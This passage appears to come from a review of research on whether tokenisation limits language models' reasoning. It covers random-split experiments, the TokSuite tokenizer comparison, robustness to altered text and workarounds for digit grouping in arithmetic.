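Except on four tasks specially chosen in *Broken Tokens?*, models nearly always did best with their usual tokens. These experiments therefore show how much a model depends on familiar splits, but not that those splits cause its mistakes. For English, they are evidence against tokenisation having a large effect on general reasoning, since a model that can mostly handle random splits is unlikely to make many of its mistakes because of the usual ones.

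Training can also reduce a model's dependence on familiar splits. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that random splits cut the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8 percent. Fine-tuning with random splits made the model much more robust without lowering its accuracy on ordinary tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi found that similar fine-tuning on English text alone also helped in other languages.

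A model's answer to an individual question can still depend on how the text is split. In a 2026 study, Jain and colleagues gave OLMo 2 7B the same maths and programming problems in many different splits. Some splits made the model fail problems it normally solved. Others led it to solve problems it had missed in repeated attempts with the usual tokens, and these are the best candidates for failures in ordinary reasoning that the tokenizer caused. But a model's answers vary for many reasons, and it might have solved some of these problems with more attempts using the usual tokens.

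### Models that differ only in their tokenizers

In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design and mix of training text, each with a different published tokenizer. They then tested the models on easy questions in five languages, altered in ways users might alter them, with typing errors, look-alike letters from other alphabets, decorative characters or mathematical notation.

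Thirteen of the 14 models lost between 22 and 27 percent of their score on average, and the other lost 17 percent. The choice among popular tokenizers made little difference, although their vocabularies range from 259 to more than 256,000 entries. The most robust tokenizer was TokenMonster's, which has only 32,000 entries, learned from English. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that it did well because it gives a word similar tokens regardless of capitals and spacing. However, the model that used it did worse on unaltered questions.

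Some individual design choices had a much larger effect. Thirteen of the models lost more than half their score when the text contained decorative Unicode characters. The model with XGLM's tokenizer lost only 11 percent, because that tokenizer first converts such characters to plain ones.

Altıntaş and colleagues also trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with Llama 3.2's tokenizer. On altered questions, the two smaller models each lost 26 percent of their score and the largest lost 22 percent. They conclude that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than size does. However, results from models of up to 7 billion parameters are weak evidence about the largest commercial models. The test also consists of short multiple-choice questions, so it measures whether a model still recognises an altered question and hardly tests multi-step reasoning.

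### Working around the tokens

A model can often make up for badly split numbers by rewriting the problem. *Tokenization counts* used examples to get GPT-3.5 to repeat each sum with commas before answering, and the model then did nearly as well as when the sum had commas from the start. Adding commas only to the answer helped less, so the model needed the regrouped numbers in its context. *IGC* avoids the problem by building a calculator into the model, and a chatbot that runs code can use a program to compute the sum.

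The tokenizer may still have caused the failures that these repairs fix. If a model fails on a sum with the digits grouped one way and solves it after rewriting them in another grouping, the grouping is the most likely cause of the failure. The repairs do make such failures less important in practice. Baeumel and colleagues limit their argument to models that answer directly, and leave open what happens when a model can write down intermediate results.

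The effect also seems weaker in larger models. The gap between the two groupings was small in the June 2023 version of GPT-4 but widened again in GPT-4 Turbo, which *Tokenization counts* presumes to be a smaller model.

Tokenisation does not explain every error. Models still miscounted letters when every letter was a separate token, and most of Bolmo's improvement on letter tasks came from practice rather than from reading bytes.

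Mathematics gives a further reason to doubt that tokens limit reasoning in general. Jain and colleagues note that leading models could already handle complicated maths and programming when they still failed to count the letters in a word. Models can also do maths nearly as well when text is split into tokens at random. On MATH, a benchmark of hard maths problems, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 53.9 percent with its usual tokens and 51.5 percent with a random split.

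A model can score well on average but fail on one type of problem. When numbers were written without commas, GPT-3.5 got three-quarters of long sums right, but it failed on more than nine in ten of those whose answer had more digits than the numbers being added. A benchmark with few such sums would not reveal this failure.

The clean tests described here all used open models with at most 12 billion parameters. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so *Tokenization counts* had to use commas to change how numbers were split. For the strongest closed models, the developers are best placed to test whether a different split would change the answers.
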